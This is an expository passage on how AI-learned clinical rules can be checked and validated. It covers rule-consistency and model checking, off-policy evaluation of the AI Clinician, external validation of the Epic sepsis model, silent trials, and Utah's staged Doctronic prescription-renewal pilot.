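*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, reports that the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because a rule had the wrong context. Some of what it flagged was not an error, because the checker flags every combination of conditions that has no rule, even an impossible one such as a pregnant man. Redundant rules may also do no harm until somebody changes one copy and forgets the other. Suwa and colleagues therefore wanted an expert to decide which findings were real errors.

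The same check would help with learned rules. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer believed it had a duty to clean the river at 30% dirt and another at 40%, and the checker would have listed the second as subsumed by the first. In a vertigo clinic, an agent might learn both the three-test rule and a ban on the Hallpike test for patients with unstable necks. The table would show a conflict for those patients, and a reviewer could add the missing exception. However, each extra yes/no condition doubles the number of rows in the table, so ten conditions give 1,024 rows.

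A set of wrong rules can also be consistent. If an agent learned that two tests are enough for every dizzy patient, the checker would find no conflict and no gap.

### Checking a whole protocol against safety requirements

Rules that look right one at a time can still go wrong in sequence. Model checking is a way to find such faults. A program explores every state that a modelled process can reach, and if some path breaks a stated requirement, it prints that path as a counterexample. Researchers write the requirements in temporal logic. AG(*p*) means that *p* is true in every state on every path, and AF(*p*) means that every path eventually reaches a state where *p* is true. The requirement that a treatment plan must always come to an end is then:

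AG(started → AF(completed or rejected or aborted))

Bäumler and colleagues checked about 400 requirements on their jaundice model in 3.5 hours, 360 about its structure and 40 about its medical aims. They made no assumptions about how a baby's bilirubin would behave, so the program had to consider every possible course. To keep the search manageable, they replaced each timed condition with a value that switches between true and false at random. This can produce impossible sequences of events, so a person has to inspect each counterexample and discard the false alarms.

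One medical requirement was that intensive light therapy must lower bilirubin within four to six hours or else stop. The program found a path on which the level did not fall and the therapy continued. The published stopping condition may explain how this could happen. It stops the therapy if the level is still in the range for intensive treatment and has not fallen enough, or if the level is outside that range and ordinary light therapy has not failed. This leaves out a baby who moved to intensive therapy because ordinary therapy had failed, and whose level is outside the intensive range. Bäumler and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who built the model, so the guideline may not have been at fault. They found many other forgotten cases of this kind.

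Chen, Avrunin and colleagues (2008), in *Analyzing Medical Processes*, found faults in a procedure that nurses use. They modelled a 40-item checklist for blood transfusion from a standard nursing reference, together with the work of the hospital's blood bank. One requirement was that a nurse who asks the bank to prepare blood will eventually collect it:

AG(requested → AF(collected))

The program found a path on which the blood bank had no current blood type for the patient and could not prepare anything. The checklist assumed that someone had already established the type. The clinicians on the project first added a step in which the nurse draws a sample once the bank reports the problem. The revised process met the requirement, but the nurse could still finish every other preparation before drawing the sample, which could put the patient at risk during the wait. The team then moved the check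 to before the request. The first repair had passed because the requirement used the word "eventually", which sets no deadline. This is a good reason to include time limits in safety requirements wherever the method allows.

The requirements themselves can be wrong. The clinicians had asked that the nurse always check the patient's identity bracelet before a transfusion. The program reported a violation because a patient who refuses consent never reaches that step. Chen and colleagues also warn that a check on an inaccurate model reveals nothing about the real process and may lead to "dangerous overconfidence". Each check took about ten seconds, but agreeing on the model and the requirements took weekly meetings over several months.

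Formal checking can be worth the effort. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* modelled two protocols and presented the problems it found to a panel of medical experts, who judged them serious. For an agent in a vertigo clinic, a few simple requirements would probably provide most of the benefit. One might be that nobody goes home with a diagnosis of BPPV unless the record contains either a Hallpike result or a reason for omitting the test. At least 22 of the London patients went home with that diagnosis and no recorded test, which would have broken this requirement unless staff had noted a reason.

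### Would the three-test rule pass?

Conformance checking compares a rule, or a record of care, with a guideline. The result can differ between patient groups, as the Rostov rule shows. Li and colleagues justify the three tests by saying that they assess different systems (vestibular, nervous and motor balance), which helps doctors tell types of vertigo apart. Their rule covers every doctor and does not distinguish between patients.

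For a patient who gets dizzy when changing position and whose eyes are otherwise steady, the rule matches the expert guidance on the Hallpike test. The other two tests need support from other sources, and experts disagree about the stepping test.

For a patient with continuous vertigo and involuntary eye movements, the guidance endorses HINTS instead of the Hallpike test. The Rostov rule requires the Hallpike test and does not mention HINTS, so a doctor who followed only the rule could miss a stroke. The rule also makes no exception for patients with an unstable neck.

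So a rule that faithfully copied the Rostov clinic's practice would fail as written, because it covers too many patients. The Hallpike requirement would pass if a reviewer limited it to patients with positional dizziness and healthy necks. The Romberg and stepping tests could stay as a local choice.

When analysts compare recorded care with a guideline, the score depends heavily on which exceptions they allow. In the second part of the London study, 62% of the older patients completed the Hallpike test after a fall. If the 26 who declined the test or were not fit to have it count as justified exceptions, the rate rises to 63 out of 76, or 83%. The 13 patients who missed the test because no bed was available still count as failures, but by the hospital rather than the examiner.

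Sometimes the mismatch reveals a fault in the protocol instead. *Using Critiquing for Improving Medical Protocols* compared a paediatrician's recorded actions in a set of test cases with a formal version of the jaundice protocol, to improve the protocol.

### Learning from the best doctors or from all of them

If common practice is often poor, an agent might do better to learn only from good doctors. Stanford Medicine's *How should an algorithm generate recommendations for patient care?* describes how Jason Wang, Jonathan Chen and colleagues tested this idea. They used hospital records from 2010 to 2013 to compare how many of each clinician's patients died within 30 days with how many deaths a computer model predicted. Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had unusually low patient mortality and 110 unusually high.

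The researchers then assembled matched groups of 1,046 patients seen by low-mortality clinicians, 1,046 seen by high-mortality clinicians, and 5,230 seen by clinicians of all kinds. An algorithm similar to Amazon's product recommender learned from each group which orders to suggest for six common diagnoses, such as pneumonia. The researchers compared its suggestions with two references, clinical guidelines and the care of patients who had done better than expected. The AUC here is the probability that a list of suggestions ranks an order the reference supports above one it does not.

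| Source of the suggested orders | AUC against guidelines, across six diagnoses | Mean AUC against the care of patients who did well |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| The hospital's own order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

Learning from all clinicians worked at least as well as learning from the apparent experts, and both did better than the order sets that hospital staff had written by hand. Chen's explanation is that individual doctors' odd habits cancel out in a large group. But the full group also supplied five times as many patients, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. The order sets may also have been at a disadvantage because they do not rank their contents.

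Averaging across doctors can't remove a habit that most of them share, such as prescribing hydroxychloroquine in the first wave of COVID-19. A high AUC also doesn't rule out a dangerous suggestion near the top of the list. These results are a good reason to learn from many clinicians, but a reviewer would still have to compare each rule with the guideline.

### Language models as translators and judges

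Language models could do much of the work of translating guidelines, but they make mistakes. AgentMD, a system that Ahn describes, extracts risk calculators from the medical literature and applies them to patients. Its computing logic was correct 87.6% of the time, and its interpretation of the results was correct 89.0% of the time. If the first figure holds for each calculator, about six of every 50 that a hospital installed would have faulty logic. A person could catch most of these errors by comparing each calculator with its source before use.

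In tests by Goodell and colleagues, correct task-specific calculators removed most of the agents' wrong answers and helped more than document retrieval or a general code interpreter alone. Ahn concludes that validated tools should do the computing while the language model chooses the tool and explains the result. The same division of labour would suit guidelines. A clinician would approve the translated rule once, and an ordinary program would then apply it in the same way to every patient.

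Other developers train the model itself to follow guidelines. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) describes one such model, GUIDER, and warns that it can produce fluent recommendations that are wrong or out of date. Several of the paper's measures use another language model as a judge, and they test agreement with reference answers and guideline paths. The researchers leave clinical safety for clinicians to assess separately.

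Even when a recommendation cites a guideline, a reviewer still has to open the guideline and check that it supports the recommendation. In the test of Ferber's cancer agent, only 194 of the 257 references (75.5%) matched the statements they were supposed to support.

The way a program scores adherence matters as well. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) gives an agent 100 points if its first scan is the preferred one for the disease, 50 if it is an acceptable alternative and 0 otherwise, including when the agent orders no scan. That is reasonable for diseases that call for imaging. For BPPV it would give 0 to an agent that correctly relied on a bedside test. The paper also scores the order of investigations:

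concordance = pairs of steps in the reference order / all pairs of steps compared

Suppose the reference order is examination, blood test, ultrasound, CT scan, which gives six pairs of steps. An agent that did the CT scan before the ultrasound but kept everything else in order would score 5/6, or 0.83. The score weights all pairs equally, although some reversals matter much more than others.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), an agent's drug orders followed guidelines more often than those of language-model agents, and more often than the first-day care in patients' records. If the developers had graded the agent only on agreement with the doctors, they would have counted some of its better orders as errors. A reviewer can also trace each order back through the choices and checks that led to it.

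### When the rule and the guideline disagree

A learned rule can be right even when it conflicts with a guideline. Guidelines contradict one another, as they do on the stepping test, and they go out of date. A program using the edition from before the hydroxychloroquine warning would have had no basis for flagging the drug. GUIDER's developers add that their guidelines come mainly from high-income countries and may contain disputed assumptions about demographic groups.

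Patients with several diseases are a harder problem because most guidelines cover one disease at a time. If a patient has had a stroke and then develops a bleeding ulcer, one guideline may recommend drugs to prevent clots while another recommends stopping them. A table like ONCOCIN's that combined the two guidelines would show the conflict but not how to resolve it. Experienced doctors do resolve such conflicts, and an agent that learned how from their records might have knowledge that neither guideline contains. Rejecting every rule that departs from a guideline would discard that knowledge.

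The checker could send mismatches to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. Suwa and colleagues proposed much the same in 1982, with an expert explaining why an apparent error was acceptable and the program storing the explanation for later checks. In the vertigo clinic, a doctor could approve a departure from the guideline for patients with unstable necks once, and it would become a written exception. The agent should not act on the disputed rule while it waits for the answer.

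This is practical only if reviewers judge rules rather than individual patients. Care in the South Australian homes met the guideline indicators about half the time, so a program that queried every departure there would overwhelm the staff with questions. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer, by contrast, accepted about 13 rules when five were in force, and a clinician could probably review that many in an afternoon.

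Sending mismatches to a person does not catch a mistake that the rule and the guideline share. For example, a rule to fit stroke patients with compression stockings would have matched the guideline's mistaken advice, so nobody would have been asked to check it.

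## Testing a rule on past records and in silent trials

A mistake that a learned rule shares with the guideline can still show up in patient outcomes. Analysts can look for such mistakes by applying the rule to past records, or by running it on current patients while hiding its output from the staff. Neither test changes anyone's care, so a hospital can do both before it lets an agent act.

### Derivation, validation and impact

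Researchers usually develop a clinical prediction rule in three stages. They derive it from one group of patients, validate it on new patients (preferably at other hospitals), and then study whether care improves when clinicians use it.

The Ottawa ankle rules went through all three. Emergency doctors used to X-ray most people with an injured ankle, though fewer than 15% of the X-rays showed a fracture. According to *Traumatic Ankle Injuries in the Emergency Department*, a doctor following the rules orders an X-ray only if the patient was unable to walk four steps both just after the injury and in the department, or has tenderness at certain points on the ankle bones.

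*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) compared a hospital that adopted the rules with one that did not. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital that adopted the rules and rose by 2% at the other. The rules detected all 74 ankle fractures and all 19 midfoot fractures.

A larger study followed at eight Canadian hospitals. Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995), in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, taught the rules to more than 200 doctors with a one-hour lecture, pocket cards and posters. Among 12,777 adults, the share sent for an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% in the year before the rules were introduced to 60.9% in the year after. The researchers then telephoned patients who had gone home with no fracture found. Seven of the 1,301 who had not had an X-ray turned out to have a fracture (0.5%), and doctors had applied the rules correctly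 to only one of the seven. Three of the 732 who had been X-rayed also turned out to have a fracture (0.4%). All ten patients healed without lasting effects.

The doctors were free to overrule the rules. Six of the 1,090 important fractures were in patients for whom the rules did not call for an X-ray, but doctors ordered one anyway, mostly because the ankle was badly swollen. An agent that followed the rules without exception would have missed all six fractures. So even a successful impact study does not show that a rule is safe without a clinician's judgement.

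The rules have also worked well outside Canada. In *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006) tested them on 200 patients. The rules detected all 37 fractures and would have spared about 40% of the patients without a fracture an X-ray. With only 37 fractures, however, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 8%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, a rough statistical guide under which a test that makes no errors in *n* cases could still have a true error rate as high as 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). The larger Canadian numbers make a rate that high very unlikely. According to *Evaluating Compliance With the Ottawa Rules*, the rules are now part of the guidance from NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England's health service.

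### A popular model that did badly elsewhere

The Epic Sepsis Model reached hundreds of American hospitals before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released the model in 2018 to warn staff when a patient was developing sepsis. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 (0.5 is no better than chance).

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of a sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, in which the AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* puts its sensitivity at 33%, which means it missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally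 Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies, with a total of 922,754 patients or stays, and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traces the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Its developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, though doctors sometimes miss it. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team removed this advantage by excluding scores from after the clinician had acted. An agent that learns its rules from doctors' orders could fail in the same way, by telling doctors what they already know.

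Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

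| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score (0–100) that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But the threshold varied so much between sites that a hospital could not safely use another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

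The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before it could score them. Counting those patients as misses lowers the share of sepsis cases it caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

The test also depended on what clinicians did, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. The alerts were live, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests this effect was small. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

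### Replaying a treatment rule

Analysts can test a prediction by waiting to see what happens. A rule that chooses treatments is harder to test, because the records show only how patients fared under the treatments their doctors chose. Pace (2025) points out in *Predictions, Policies, Rewards* that trying different strategies on patients would put them at serious risk, so programs have to learn from records.

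Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different policy. A policy is a way of choosing an action in each situation, and can consist of one rule or many. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation and silent trials for choosing between models before anyone pays for a randomized trial.

The best-known method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new rule would have done. Suppose 100 patients have similar records. Doctors gave 20 of them a drug early, and 16 of the 20 survived. The new rule would give the drug early to all 100. Each of the 20 counts as five patients, so the estimated survival under the rule is 5 × 16 / 100, or 80%. The other 80 patients get a weight of zero because the rule would have treated them differently.

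Over several decisions, the weights multiply:

*ρ*ᵢ = ∏ₜ [ *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *μ*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ]

estimated value = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *ρ*ᵢ*G*ᵢ

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the weight of patient *i*. At each step *t*, *π* is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action *a*ₜ in the recorded state *s*ₜ, and *μ* is the probability that the clinicians would. *G*ᵢ is the patient's outcome, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death, and *n* is the number of patients.

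The multiplication uses up records quickly. Suppose the new policy always picks one definite action, and the clinicians agree with it at 80% of steps, independently each time. The chance that they agree at all ten steps of a record is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

Only about 11% of the ten-step records can then help to judge the policy. Out of 1,000 patients, 893 get a weight of zero and 107 remain, each with a weight of about 9.3. About 350 patients would remain with 90% agreement, and one with 50% agreement.

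Even the remaining records may not count equally. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (Σ *ρ*ᵢ)² / Σ *ρ*ᵢ²

If all 107 patients have the same weight, the effective sample size is 107. If 100 of them have a weight of 9 and the other seven have a weight of 100, because doctors rarely give such patients the treatment they received, the effective sample size drops to 33. Those seven patients make up 44% of the total weight, so one unexpected death among them could change the conclusion about the policy.

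The method therefore works best for policies that closely resemble current practice, which least need testing. If no doctor has ever done what a rule requires, the records contain no evidence of how well that rule would work.

Analysts also have to estimate *μ*, because the records don't show how likely a doctor was to choose something else. Small errors in this estimate compound with each step. If the true probability of agreement is 0.80 per step and the analyst estimates 0.75, every ten-step weight will be almost twice as large as it should be. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* cancels an error that affects all patients equally, but not one that affects some more than others.

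### What the records leave out

Importance sampling assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced both the clinicians' choice of treatment and the patient's outcome, so that among patients with the same records, the choice was as good as random.

This assumption often fails in bedside medicine. Among the 100 patients in the example, doctors may have given the drug early to the 20 who looked worst. The other 80 would then have done better than those 20, and the estimate of 80% survival would be too low. If the doctors instead held the drug back from patients who were clearly dying, the estimate would be too high. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data had a similar cause, because extra care made patients with asthma look low-risk.

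*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* notes that hospitals cannot electronically record the water a patient loses through the skin and breath. A program working from the charted figures may therefore recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

A larger database narrows the margin of error around the estimate but leaves the estimate wrong by the same amount.

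### The AI Clinician

The most discussed test of this kind concerns the AI Clinician, a program that Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018 to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it works. The developers divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston into four-hour blocks. For each block, the program assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each drug. It learned from whether patients were alive 90 days after entering intensive care.

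Komorowski and colleagues reported that off-policy evaluation gave the program's choices a higher value than the doctors' own. They also reported that, in a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's suggestions.

Both results are open to serious objections. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour blocks. If the doctors and the program agreed in 80% of blocks, only about 1.8% of three-day records would match in every block, or roughly 300 out of 17,083. The program chooses among 25 combinations of doses, so 80% is probably higher than the real rate of agreement.

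The finding about matching doses is also weak evidence, because mildly ill patients need little of either drug. Doctors and the program will therefore tend to agree about them, and most of them survive. Sorting patients into 750 states adds to the problem, since two patients in the same state can differ in ways obvious to a doctor.

In a later study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, including Komorowski, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous decisions. They counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made each one in 984,269 recorded decision points. In the table, blood pressure is the mean arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury, and central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

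| Hazardous decision | Decision points at risk | Share where doctors did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor, with blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, with blood pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid, with normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 37.4% |

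The AI Clinician made three of these four types of hazardous decision less often than the doctors did. The difference for the third type in the table was not statistically significant. In total, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician made 20,079.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which they had found by trial and error was enough to change its behaviour. The number of such decisions fell to 18,929, or 12% below the doctors'. In 1.9% of cases, however, the program still recommended a dose that its own developers considered hazardous. The penalty made the program less likely to recommend such doses but did not forbid them, whereas a simple filter could have blocked them all. The counts also come from the data used for training, so they do not measure how the program would behave with new patients.

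Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, probably not always by mistake. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill in other respects, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Some were probably dying patients for whom active treatment was no longer appropriate, despite efforts to exclude them. Some of the patients who got the maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure may have had a bleed around the brain, for which doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose. The data don't include the doctors' reasons in either case.

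Counting hazards is still easier in practice than off-policy evaluation, because analysts do not have to guess how patients would have fared and can use every record in which the hazard could arise, not just the few where doctor and program agree throughout. Reviewers could count hazards for almost any learned rule. In a vertigo clinic, they might count how often an agent would have ordered a Hallpike test for a patient with an unstable neck.

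The same study shows why a high off-policy score should be treated with suspicion. The original AI Clinician scored 99.5, the retrained version 90 and the doctors 0. In 2018, the program earned 100 points for each patient who survived and lost 100 for each who died. If the later study kept that scale, a score of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, which is not credible for sepsis in intensive care. Festor and colleagues warn that these values depend directly on the reward function, and they describe the original program as a proof of concept that was never meant for real use in that form.

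A randomized trial would be a stronger test because chance would decide who gets the treatment the program recommends. Such evidence is still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, reports that most studies of AI-guided treatment still rely on past records. It describes decision support as appropriate at this stage but calls for stronger evidence before any program treats patients unsupervised.

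### Running the rule in silence

Tests on past records also miss technical faults, because analysts usually clean the data first. In a silent trial, the program has to work with data as they arrive, while its output stays hidden from the people treating the patients.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a silent trial that caught a serious fault in their program. The program used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. Many such kidneys recover without treatment, but the children may still go through years of scans and some painful tests. The developers trained the program on images of 1,643 kidneys and tested it on a random fifth they had held back. It did well, with an AUC of 0.90.

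From August to December 2020, the clinical team at a children's hospital in Toronto treated patients as usual while a separate research team ran the program on the same patients' ultrasound images and recorded its predictions. The program labelled all 523 kidneys as blocked, and its AUC was 0.50.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients. The new children were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of them had the blockage on the right side. But when the program took age and side into account, the AUC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, a difference a doctor looking at the screen might never notice. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84. The held-back fifth could not have revealed this fault, because those images had the same format as the rest.

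The researchers had used the trial's data to find the remedy, so they needed new patients to confirm it. They retrained the program and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.92.

In one silent trial, Schinkel and colleagues monitored a program in real time with its output hidden and found that its performance stayed stable even though the clinical context changed. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) included the trial in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, their review of 18 studies of medical AI after the development stage.

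### What to compare, for how long, and what counts as a pass

Researchers running a silent trial need something to compare the hidden output with. For a prediction, this can be the eventual outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a program that estimated, on admission, how long each child would stay in hospital. The researchers stored its estimates for 1,052 admissions over six months and compared them with the actual stays. For agents that write reports or treatment plans, Truhn and Kather (2026) suggest in *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* comparing the hidden answer with the signed report or the minutes of the tumor board, the meeting where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment.

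Comparing an agent's decisions with clinicians' decisions can reward the agent for copying their mistakes. In the kidney study, a blockage counted as real if the child eventually had surgery. If the surgeons operated too often, a program that had learned to do the same would have scored well. Reviewers could reduce this problem by judging the cases where the agent and doctor disagree, without being told who made which decision, but they would still miss mistakes that both make.

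Silent trials have no agreed length. El Arab and colleagues cite another 2026 review that found no formal guidance and wide differences in how researchers report such trials. The number of relevant patients matters more than the number of months. By the rule of three, a clinic would need about 300 relevant patients without an error to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%. The least busy neurologist in Rostov saw roughly 34 vertigo patients a year and would need almost nine years to see 300. A small clinic would have to pool its patients with other clinics or accept that the trial will catch only common errors.

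The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Kwong and colleagues aimed for a sensitivity of 90% because their clinical experts thought a missed blockage would do more harm than a false alarm. In the second trial, the program reached 99%, but its specificity was only 52%. These figures imply that only about one in five flagged kidneys had a blockage. That may be good enough for deciding which children can skip further tests, but it would be a poor basis for booking an operation. The team also checked that sensitivity stayed above 90% for boys and girls, for each make of ultrasound machine and for patients from different areas.

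Tests should measure more than accuracy. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* adds the number of alerts staff would receive. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* includes whether the necessary data arrive reliably and on time. For programs that choose treatments, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends counting how often a patient is of a type that the training data did not cover. A silent trial can also expose a mistake in how the developers chose their patients. *DEPLOYR* gives the example of excluding people based on something nobody could have known at the time of the prediction.

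For the three-test rule, the agent could log the tests it would order at each visit while the doctors worked as usual. The clinic might require it to order all three tests for nearly every vertigo patient, and never to order a Hallpike test for someone with an unstable neck. Even one Hallpike order for such a patient would be a reason to stop and correct the rule, however good the average results looked.

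### What a silent trial cannot show

An agent that takes several steps is harder to test silently than a program that makes one prediction. Suppose the agent would have skipped the Hallpike test, but the doctor performs it and finds BPPV. The result enters the record, and the agent uses it to choose the right treatment. Its later decisions look sound only because the doctor performed the test it would have wrongly skipped. Analysts could withhold the results of any test the agent did not order, but they could not supply results for tests that only the agent ordered.

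A silent trial cannot measure whether patients would do better under a new treatment rule, because they still receive the treatment their doctors choose. To estimate this, analysts would have to rely on off-policy evaluation and its assumptions.

A silent trial may also be impossible once staff depend on a program. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts to care for patients. The researchers could therefore run only the old version silently, after the new one had replaced it.

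Most importantly, nobody responds to hidden output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running cannot directly establish whether a program reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. It also cannot show whether clinicians would follow bad advice, ignore good advice or stop checking for themselves. If the vertigo agent logs only two of the three tests, the doctor still does all three because the log is hidden. Once the agent places the orders, the doctor may notice the missing test and add it, or may assume the agent had a reason to leave it out.

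## Releasing an agent in stages under clinicians' review

In a staged release, an agent is gradually given more freedom to act. At first, a clinician approves each action before it takes effect. If that goes well, the agent acts without prior approval and a clinician reviews every action afterwards, and later only a sample of them. Unlike a silent trial, a staged release affects patients' care, so it can show how clinicians respond to the agent's decisions.

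At the first stage in the vertigo clinic, a doctor would approve each set of tests before the agent ordered it. At the second, the agent would place the orders and the doctor would review all of them that evening. At the third, the doctor might review one in ten. If an evening review finds that a stepping test is missing, the clinic can call the patient back. But the review may come too late for a patient with a stroke whom the agent has sent home, so a rule about sending patients home should probably always stay at the first stage.

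The clinic should write down its conditions before the release starts. For example, it might let a rule move up a stage after 300 uses without an unsafe order, and suspend the rule after a single Hallpike test on a patient with an unstable neck. It might also require the agent to hand over to a doctor whenever the record contradicts itself. The conditions should also cover moving down a stage after a software update or a change to a rule, because the earlier reviews were of a different version of the agent.

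### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah is trying this with real patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend some state rules for a company, though not federal law on medical devices, to see whether its technology is safe. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose program renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewals.

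A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The program checks the photo against prescription records in the Surescripts network and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance. The original list of eligible drugs had 192 entries, from vitamin supplements to blood thinners.

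Reports differ on how many cases physicians must review before the program may act alone. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today (2026) that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the same figure. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, instead requires review for "the first 250 patients processed through the system", whatever drug they take. The list has nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions per class would mean 2,250 reviews. The state may apply this stricter count in practice, but the signed agreement does not require it.

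| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

The program must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside guidelines, is clinically complex, or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

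The conditions for moving to the next phase are much vaguer. The agreement lists measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the program, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the program must show "consistent safety" before phase two, but doesn't define the term. The kidney-scan researchers in Toronto, by contrast, set a target sensitivity of 90%. However, either Utah or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

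These reviews check decisions about individual patients, not the rules behind them. According to the agreement, Doctronic's program applies clinical guidelines, and its developers trained it on established medical protocols. Nothing in the agreement suggests that the program learned its rules by watching clinicians, but it mentions "feedback loops" that would feed clinical outcomes into later training, so learned rules could enter the program over time. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how staged release works in practice, but it has not yet tested the method on learned rules.

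### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

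A second physician then reviewed the cases the first had queried. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of renewal requests.

| Program's decision | Physicians' view | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 4 |
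| Renew | Neither accepted the renewal | 2 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician found this overcautious | 9 |

The 91% figure is more informative. Because the second physician saw only the queried cases, a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might have had concerns about some of the 66 renewals that the first accepted.

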